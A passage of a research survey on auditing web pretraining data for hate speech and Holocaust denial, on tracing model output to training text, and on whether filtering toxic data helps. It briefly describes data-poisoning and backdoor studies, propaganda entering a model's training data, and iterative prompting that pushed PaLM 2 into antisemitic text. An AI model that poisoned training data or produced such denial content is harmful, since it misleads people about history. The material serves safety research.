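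| Luccioni and Viviano | Common Crawl, late 2020 | Hate speech | Pages | HateSonar, DELIMIT, or three Hatebase matches | Looked at some flagged pages | 4.02–6.38% |
| *What's In My Big Data?* | C4 | Toxic language | Documents | Classifier | None given with the figure | 5.75% |
| *What's In My Big Data?* | C4 | Toxic language | Documents | Word list | None given with the figure | 0.01% |
| Mendu and colleagues | Common Crawl | Promotes hate or violence | Pages | GPT-4o prompt | Two specialists labelled 491 selected pages | 0.2% |
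| Mendu and colleagues | C4 and FineWeb | Promotes hate or violence | Pages | GPT-4o prompt | As above | 0.3% each |
| Nikolaev and Mattheis | Dolma | Extremism or hate speech | Documents | Two language models in turn | One expert read 30 flagged documents | 0.05% |

The Washington Post's figures for individual sites don't belong in this list, because they are shares of tokens and count everything on a site.

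Luccioni and Viviano's figures are 80 to 130 times the one for Dolma. Filtering can't explain most of that gap, because Mendu and colleagues also measured unfiltered Common Crawl pages, and Luccioni and Viviano's figures are still 20 to 30 times theirs. One reason is the treatment of pages that discuss hatred. GPT-4o classified another 1.2% of pages this way, and a word-based detector would probably have flagged many of them. Adding all of them brings Mendu and colleagues' total to 1.4%, which leaves a three- to fivefold gap. Pornographic pages that DELIMIT flagged as hate speech must account for some of that gap, and other false alarms probably account for a good deal of the rest.

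Each extra check lowered the estimate for Dolma. Gemma 4 flagged 390 of the 200,000 documents (0.20%) under the combined definition. GPT-4o mini confirmed 217 of those (0.11%), and the expert reading roughly halved the estimate again. Without the last two steps, the Dolma figure would have been close to those from Mendu and colleagues, who did no such recheck. Llama 3.3, with one of the single definitions, flagged 0.68% of the same documents. The choice of model and the amount of checking can thus change the estimate for the same dataset thirteenfold.

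C4 has the widest gap, with 5.75% by classifier and 0.01% by word list. Google had already removed pages containing words on a list, so a search for similar words finds almost nothing. In the category of offensive terms not aimed at minorities, *What's In My Big Data?* counted 47 matches in all of C4 and 236 million in OSCAR, which is also made from Common Crawl.

The lower figures are more believable for text that promotes hatred. Tonneau and colleagues' human readers found hate in 0.7% of tweets, and web text, which includes shops, manuals and recipe sites, is unlikely to be several times more hateful than Twitter. But web pages are much longer than tweets, so pages that contain a hateful comment could be more common than pages that are hateful as a whole.

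### A design for measuring denial

With stratified sampling, an auditor can estimate the prevalence of Holocaust denial much more precisely than with a simple random sample of the same size, by reading more documents where denial is likely. The auditor divides the dataset into groups, samples each at its own rate, and weights the results to correct for the different rates. Known sites and typical phrases define the groups where denial is common. Each document goes into the first group it fits, so none is counted twice. The numbers here are invented and assume a dataset of 5 billion documents.

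| Group | Documents | Read | Denial found | Each find represents | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pages on known denial sites | 20,000 | 400 | 240 | 50 | 12,000 |
| Other pages with a phrase typical of deniers | 200,000 | 1,000 | 150 | 200 | 30,000 |
| Other pages that mention the Holocaust | 10 million | 4,000 | 8 | 2,500 | 20,000 |
| Random remainder | 4.99 billion | 2,000 | 0 | 2.5 million | 0 |

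Excluding the remainder, the estimate is 62,000 documents, or about 1 in 80,000, with an interval from roughly 47,000 to 77,000. This estimate required 5,400 readings. A simple random sample would need about 5.6 million documents for the same margin of error, and a random sample of 5,400 documents would most likely contain no denial.

Including the remainder adds 2,000 readings that turn up nothing, but without it the audit would measure only denial that the auditor's lists could find. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) illustrates this risk with an existing Twitter dataset that combined keyword search and random sampling. For every ten hateful posts with a known hate word, the dataset had about one without. Keyword search alone would have missed the posts without a known hate word, and the resulting data would not have shown that anything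 was missing.

In this example, finding no denial in 2,000 documents from the remainder is still consistent with up to 7.5 million denial documents there, so the 62,000 is a minimum. Screening more documents with a language model can lower that limit. If the model screened 2 million documents from the remainder and people confirmed none of its flags, the limit would be about 7,500 if the model recognised all denial, or 11,000 if it recognised 70%. This scale is manageable, since Mendu and colleagues put 3 million pages through GPT-4o. The model's recall would have to be measured on web pages like those in the remainder, where denial is by definition indirect, and it might be well below 70%.

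Pinterest's system uses a smoother version of the same idea. Dobi and colleagues give every item a chance of selection that rises with its views and with a risk score from another model, plus a small constant so that no item's chance is zero. The score is used only for sampling, not as a label. They then weight each sampled item by the inverse of its chance of selection, so a poor score makes the estimate less precise without biasing it. An auditor could replace views with tokens to estimate prevalence by token. One sample can also provide separate estimates for each language or crawl year if the auditor records those details.

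Because the weights are so uneven, one wrong "denial" label adds 50 documents to the estimate if it is on a known site, but 2.5 million if it is in the remainder. Several experts should check every positive label in the two largest groups before anyone publishes a total.

The experts should see the documents in mixed order, without knowing which group a page belongs to or how a classifier scored it, because a reader who knows that a page comes from a denial site is more likely to find denial in it. The web address can also help to distinguish a museum from an imitation, so a reasonable compromise is to record one label from the text alone, then show the address and record any change. Two experts should label each document independently, using separate labels for denial, distortion and text that only discusses them, and the audit should publish their agreement for each group.

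Dobi and colleagues report that using a language model instead of people at Pinterest made labelling about 15 times faster and more than 10 times cheaper, at similar quality. But Pinterest can check its model against experts every day, while the only published test on Holocaust denial covers 13 social media posts. Until there is a better test, auditors should use the model only to select documents for people to read and label.

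The same design works for other atrocities if the lists are changed. For the killings in Bucha or Srebrenica, an auditor may find few sites dedicated to denial, so most of the estimate would have to come from the sample of pages that mention the place.

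## What presence in a dataset says about a model

An audit might find an essay denying the Holocaust in FineWeb. That alone doesn't show whether a particular chatbot learned from the essay, or whether the chatbot would answer differently if its developer had left the essay out. Four claims are easy to confuse, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|
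| The page is in Common Crawl | A successful capture in the index, with article text in the saved page | Counting empty pages |
| The page is in a derived dataset | A record with the page's text, in a named version | Assuming that the filters kept whatever the crawler saved |
| A model trained on the page | The developer's exact training data, or strong signs that the model memorised the text | Assuming that every model used the popular datasets |
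| The page changed the model's output | A comparison with a model trained without it | Treating a matching sentence as proof |

A page can be missing from Common Crawl and still reach a model, through a developer's own crawler or a copy on another site.

Far more often, text is lost before it reaches the dataset. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, put test comments into saved copies of real web pages and followed them through text extraction and the filters of Dolma 3, a newer version of Dolma. Extraction kept most of the comments, but the filters discarded the great majority of the pages. A denialist comment under a news article could therefore be in Common Crawl but missing from the dataset.

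### Propaganda in Common Crawl and in Llama

In April 2026 the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, published an audit by its Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) that examined the archive and also tested a model. The audit concerns Russian and Chinese state propaganda, not antisemitism or atrocity denial, but an auditor could use the same method on a denialist tract.

DFRLab first looked for known propaganda in Common Crawl. It then gave the opening sentence of an article to Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base and checked whether the model wrote the rest. A base model has been pretrained but not fine-tuned, so it continues whatever text it receives. A finished assistant such as ChatGPT would be harder to test this way, because fine-tuning hides what the underlying model would write.

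| Material | In Common Crawl | Completed by Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Pravda network, English site | 37 articles in November 2024, about 40,000 by November 2025 | No useful test, because most of the articles are newer than the model's data |
| One RT article, January 2023 | At least 17 captures in 2023 | Almost word for word |
| Reliable Russian News, part of the Doppelgänger operation | Nearly 10,000 pages in 2023 | No |
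| Glassbridge sites | Yes, but the pages checked had no article text | No |
| Press releases on Glassbridge sites | Yes, with their text | One almost word for word |

The Pravda network is a group of pro-Kremlin websites that has used AI tools to publish millions of articles. DFRLab partly attributes the network's rapid growth in the archive to the site's sitemap, a list of pages that helps crawlers find them all. DFRLab predicts that the articles will "almost certainly" skew what future models say about Russian foreign policy.

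The count doesn't support such a confident prediction. Forty thousand pages would be about 0.002% of a single monthly snapshot, and they are spread over many snapshots. DFRLab didn't check how many would pass a dataset's filters. The articles could still matter on subjects that few other sites cover, or in languages with little text online.

DFRLab also cites research by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute in which 250 malicious documents were enough to compromise a model. According to Graf and colleagues, the documents planted a backdoor, a hidden reaction to a particular trigger. It doesn't follow that 250 propaganda articles or denial essays would change a model's usual answers about history.

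The RT article is the best evidence in the audit. It repeated a Kremlin falsehood about American biological laboratories in Ukraine, and Llama reproduced the text too closely for chance to be a serious explanation. Meta must have trained the model on that text or something very close to it. It is less certain that the text came from Common Crawl, because Meta could have collected it from RT directly or from a site that reposted it.

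Llama's failure to complete text from Doppelgänger, a long-running Russian operation, is harder to interpret. DFRLab rightly points out that a page in Common Crawl may never reach a model. But a failed completion doesn't show that Meta left the pages out, since models memorise only a small part of their training data and the nearly 10,000 captures may include few copies of any one article.

A network of Chinese PR firms runs the pro-China Glassbridge sites. Common Crawl archived only empty shells of their articles, which load with JavaScript, but the press releases on the same sites don't need it. Llama could reproduce a press release from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN about its documentary on the Iraq War, as well as some companies' phone numbers. Press releases usually appear on many sites, so Llama may have learned these from somewhere else.

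DFRLab describes individual successes and failures but doesn't say how many articles it tried. Its results therefore show that Llama memorised some propaganda, but not how much.

### What a completed text proves

Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, tested text completion on models whose training data they knew exactly. They trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model on 33.6 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, then gave it the first 25 tokens of every training document and checked whether it produced the next 25.

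The model completed 151,598 sequences. If the documents averaged about 1,000 tokens, that is only about one in 200. A model with 2.8 billion parameters completed 175,813, and one as large as Llama 3.1 405B would presumably complete many more. Even so, a model can easily have been trained on a page that it can't reproduce.

Liu and colleagues next deleted every exact copy of the memorised sequences and trained a new model from scratch. It still completed about 40% of them. Near-duplicates remained in the data for every sequence they examined. When they removed any passage that shared even five tokens in a row with a memorised sequence, the resulting model completed about 1%, and a larger share of these were predictable patterns such as counting in Roman numerals.

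*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment with a model from the Allen Institute's open OLMo series. Many of the memorised texts were software licences and other boilerplate, which appears on the web over and over. This makes it less surprising that Llama memorised press releases.

A developer who deletes a denial site can't assume that the model won't learn its texts, because excerpts and altered copies on other sites may be enough. A model that completes a passage from a famous denialist pamphlet may have learned the words from a rebuttal that quotes it. Passages that appear on denial sites and in no known rebuttal would make a better test. The auditor should also try passages written after the model's training ended, to measure how often the model completes a passage by guessing.

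### Tracing an answer to training text

When training data is public, researchers can take a model's answer and search the data for its wording. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does this for the Allen Institute's OLMo models. For the largest model, the tool searches the 3.2 billion documents (4.6 trillion tokens) from every stage of training.

The tool runs on the sorted index of infini-gram. It takes these steps:

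1. Find every run of words in the answer that also appears, word for word, in the training data. A run can't continue past the end of a sentence, and the tool drops any run that lies inside a longer one.
2. Keep the most distinctive runs. The tool multiplies together the frequencies of the words in each run, so a long run of rare words gets the lowest score. It keeps one run for every 20 tokens of the answer, or 23 runs for an answer of 458 tokens.
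3. Retrieve up to ten documents for each run.
4. Merge overlapping runs, and merge excerpts from the same document.
5. Rank the documents by how many important words they share with the question and answer.

This takes about 4.5 seconds for an average answer. The documents are only moderately relevant. On a scale from 0 to 3, GPT-4o rated the top-ranked document 1.82 on average and the top five 1.50.

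If an OLMo model writes a sentence denying that the gas chambers existed, OLMoTrace might retrieve a denial essay with the same wording, or a museum page that quotes the sentence to refute it. Either would show that the words were in the training data. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat retrieved documents as causes of the answer, or as evidence that it is true.

OLMoTrace also misses sources if the model changes the wording. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on code in which the researchers had renamed variables. It did well on very short snippets, but on those longer than 15 tokens it ranked the true source much lower than a competing method did. A paraphrased denial claim would probably cause the same problem, because each changed word breaks up a run of matching text.

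According to *Olmo 3* (2025), researchers can trace the written reasoning of the newer models in the series as well as their final answers. This gives an auditor more text to match, but a match in the reasoning is no better proof of a cause than a match in the final answer.

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, measured how far a match can be from a cause. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on C4 and asked it to complete simple facts, such as the country where a college is located. Their method, TrackStar, works with gradients. A text's gradient is a list of the small changes that training on it would make to the model's parameters. TrackStar rescales the gradients and scores each training text *m* against an answer *q*:

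influence(*m*, *q*) = *g*(*m*) · *g*(*q*)

Here *g* is the gradient rescaled to length 1. The score is close to 1 if training on the text would push the model in the same direction as training on the answer, and close to 0 if the two are unrelated.

To check the scores, Chang and colleagues gave the model one more training step on each retrieved passage and measured how much more likely the correct answer became. Ordinary keyword search was better at finding passages that stated the fact, but TrackStar's passages changed the model's prediction more. Many of those passages didn't contain the fact but reinforced, for instance, a common name or the usual kind of answer to such a question. The gap between stating the fact and influencing the prediction narrowed as the models grew.

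Training on conspiracy pages that never mention the Holocaust could contribute to a model's tendency to produce text that casts doubt on it. An audit that counts only denial pages would miss that influence.

### Guessing the data from the output

Researchers sometimes work in the opposite direction and infer a model's training data from its output. *Down the Toxicity Rabbit Hole* (Dutta, Khorramrouz and colleagues, 2024) did this with antisemitism. The researchers gave Google's PaLM 2 a sentence saying that a group of people were nice, or not nice, and asked the model to make it more toxic. They fed each answer back with the same request until the safety system blocked it or the model repeated itself.

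The test started with 1,266 national, ethnic and religious groups and later covered other models. Of the resulting 1.34 million responses from ten models, 10,484 mentioned the Holocaust. A language model classified 94.9% of these as misrepresenting it, either by denying it or blaming Jews for it. A manual check of 200 responses supported this result.

Dutta and colleagues conclude that the models had probably been trained on a considerable amount of racist and antisemitic text. That is likely true of any model trained on a web crawl, but the outputs are weak evidence of how much such text the training data contained. The researchers prompted for toxicity at every step, so the 94.9% is not a rate for ordinary conversations. A model could also learn the standard denialist claims from museums and newspapers that report and rebut them, then repeat the claims without the rebuttal when a user asks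 for something hateful.

GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 resisted the same treatment. This is evidence about their safety training, but it doesn't show that their pretraining data was clean. Dutta and colleagues found a similar problem with one Nazi term for "subhuman". Only PaLM 2 used it unprompted, which made them wonder whether Google's data contained more Nazi-sympathising text, but the other models could use the word in a sentence when asked.

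The inference is safer when researchers know the training data. The models in *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) were trained only on Polish text published before 1918. Given a period phrase about "the Jewish question" in Galicia, the smaller of two models produced a stock antisemitic figure of the time, the Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. The larger one produced an imitation of a demographic report, with invented and contradictory population figures. The stereotype must have come from the old texts, since the models had no other training data. But this is one sample on a topic the researchers chose, and a neutral news opening led to an ordinary birth notice.

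### Training with and without harmful text

Researchers can test whether harmful text changes a model by training similar models with different amounts of it. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that harmful pretraining data sometimes improves the finished system's safety and sometimes worsens it.

*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) describes an early large experiment with 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters each, some of them trained on versions of C4 with toxic documents removed. Heavier filtering made the models produce toxic text less often, but also made them worse at recognising such text after fine-tuning for that task. With the strictest filter, which removed 39% of the data, question-answering scores fell by an average of 2.7%. Some of that loss may be due to the smaller dataset.

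Longpre and colleagues also reversed the filter, removing the 8% of documents with the lowest toxicity scores. This produced the best results for recognising toxic text and raised question-answering scores by 1.7%. Selecting for "quality" improved most tasks but made the models more likely to produce toxic text, so a dataset that looks cleaner doesn't necessarily produce a less toxic model.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, avoided shrinking the data by keeping the amount of C4 text constant and adding 4chan posts to make up between 0% and 25% of the total. All the models had about 1 billion parameters. The table shows their toxicity scores, on a scale of 0 to 100, for two sets of prompts. Preference training teaches a model from pairs of better and worse answers. Steering shifts the model's internal activity away from toxicity as it generates text.

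| Later treatment | Toxigen prompts, no 4chan | Toxigen prompts, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, no 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |

The 4chan text made the untreated model more toxic but the treated models less toxic. Li and colleagues think the model formed a clearer internal concept of toxicity, which made it easier to suppress. Simple classifiers that read the model's internal activity detected toxic text slightly better when the model was trained with 25% 4chan data, which supports this explanation. A moderate amount of 4chan data also improved scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test. Steering became less effective again when 4chan made up more than 10% of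 the data.

With strong steering, 46% of 200 adversarial prompts succeeded against the clean model and 38.5% against the model trained with 4chan text. The difference is only 15 prompts, which could be chance.

The experiment's 10% share is far higher than the share found on the open web. Extremist and hateful text is estimated at about 0.05% of documents in Dolma, so the experiment doesn't show that a developer should keep everything a crawler collects.

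Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, compared removing risky text with rewriting it. Their models had 1.7 billion parameters and learned mainly from web text that a classifier had scored for safety. After pretraining, each model received safety training and then a round of harmless training on maths problems, which can undo safety training. The researchers measured how often the model then complied with harmful requests:

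| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Everything, unaltered | 38.8% |
| Only the safest documents | 43.8% |
| Safest documents, plus risky ones rewritten with context | 33.6% |
| The same, plus examples of refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus lessons on why the content is harmful | 20.0% |

Removing everything risky made the model slightly easier to misuse. The rest of the improvement came from new text, much of which taught the model to refuse, so that improvement isn't evidence for leaving hateful pages as they are. Tagging harmful passages with warnings and having the model avoid them when generating text brought the rate down to 8.4%.

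Newer work on small models gives more support for removing toxic text. In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026), 3.39% of the training sentences were toxic or hateful. Removing them clearly reduced the models' bias and slightly lowered their performance. Removing the same number of harmless sentences lowered performance just as much but reduced bias less. The performance loss therefore came from having less text, while the larger drop in bias came from removing the toxic sentences. Having a language model rewrite those sentences instead reduced bias surprisingly little.

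| Experiment | Change to the training text | Harmful or biased output | Recognising toxic text | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues | Toxic documents removed | Less | Worse | Slightly worse with heavy filtering |
| Li and colleagues | 10% from 4chan | More at first, less after later treatment | Better | About the same |
| Maini and colleagues | Only the safest documents kept | More | – | Possible loss of facts |
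| Maini and colleagues | Risky documents rewritten | Less | – | About the same |
| *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* | Toxic sentences removed | Less | – | Slightly worse |

None of these experiments tested denial of the Holocaust or any other atrocity. Maini and colleagues mention the Holocaust only as an example of history that a model should learn with proper context. The 4chan posts came from the site's "politically incorrect" board, so they presumably included antisemitism and some denial, but Li and colleagues measured toxicity, not denial.

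Longpre's and Li's teams both scored toxicity with Perspective API, which can give plainly worded denial a very low score. Longpre's strictest filter removed documents scoring above 0.3, so a polite denial essay could have passed it. A model that wrote such an essay could also have been rated harmless.

### Removing, explaining or correcting denial

The argument for removing denial text is that later training may hide a claim without erasing it. In Maini and colleagues' test, safety training brought every model's rate of harmful answers close to zero, but the ordinary model's rate rose steeply when it was then trained on maths. The BabyLM result also suggests that removal works as intended and has few drawbacks. Denial is rare enough that deleting it would hardly shrink a dataset. But an imprecise filter could also remove histories of the camps, much as word lists have removed text about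 minorities.

People who would rather keep the text argue that a model must be trained on a claim to recognise it. Longpre's and Li's results support this for toxic language. The argument is less convincing for denial, because museums and historians already explain what deniers say and why it is false. A model could learn to recognise denial from their pages without training on any denial essays, but nobody has tested whether that would be enough.

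Rewriting denial pages to add context would be a compromise, and Maini and colleagues have the best evidence for it. But rewriting may drop important details. They had a language model turn a web page about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, into a conversation between a parent and a child, and the printed excerpt no longer mentions the year or the place. Readers need accurate dates, places and numbers to answer a denier, so people would have to check the rewritten text.

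Developers who rely on later training can point to an experiment by Graf and colleagues, who planted text favouring one of two competing companies, such as Citroën over Renault, and measured the models' preferences. In their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, the planted text raised the preference by about 19 percentage points before fine-tuning and by less than three afterwards. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect. Holocaust denial may well have less effect to begin with, because the web contains a great deal of accurate text about the Holocaust, whereas brand preferences have no agreed answer. However, later training doesn't protect anyone who uses a base model directly, and users can retrain models whose weights are public.

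*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) found that filtering can make later training easier. The researchers removed medical content from the training data token by token, and the model learned to refuse medical questions at least as well as an unfiltered model. Removing whole documents worked poorly. The paper attributes the token-level result to the model's unfamiliarity with medical words, which makes them easy to recognize, whereas toxic text consists of words the model has seen in other contexts. Denial is more like toxic text, since deniers use the same names and places as historians.

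On present evidence, removing pages that clearly endorse denial while keeping the rebuttals seems the most sensible choice, provided that people check the filter's precision. An experiment could test this directly by training four versions of a small model:

| Version | Denial pages | Rebuttals |
|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes |
| B | No | Yes |
| C | Yes | No |
| D | No | No |

All four would need the same total amount of text, with harmless pages making up the difference. Researchers could then ask each model about the facts of the Holocaust, have it continue politely worded denial prompts, and test how well it distinguishes denial from rebuttal, both before and after safety training. Each of Li and colleagues' training runs took less than 12 hours on 16 high-end graphics processors, so a university group could afford to repeat the experiment with several amounts of denial text, including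 the tiny share likely found on the web.
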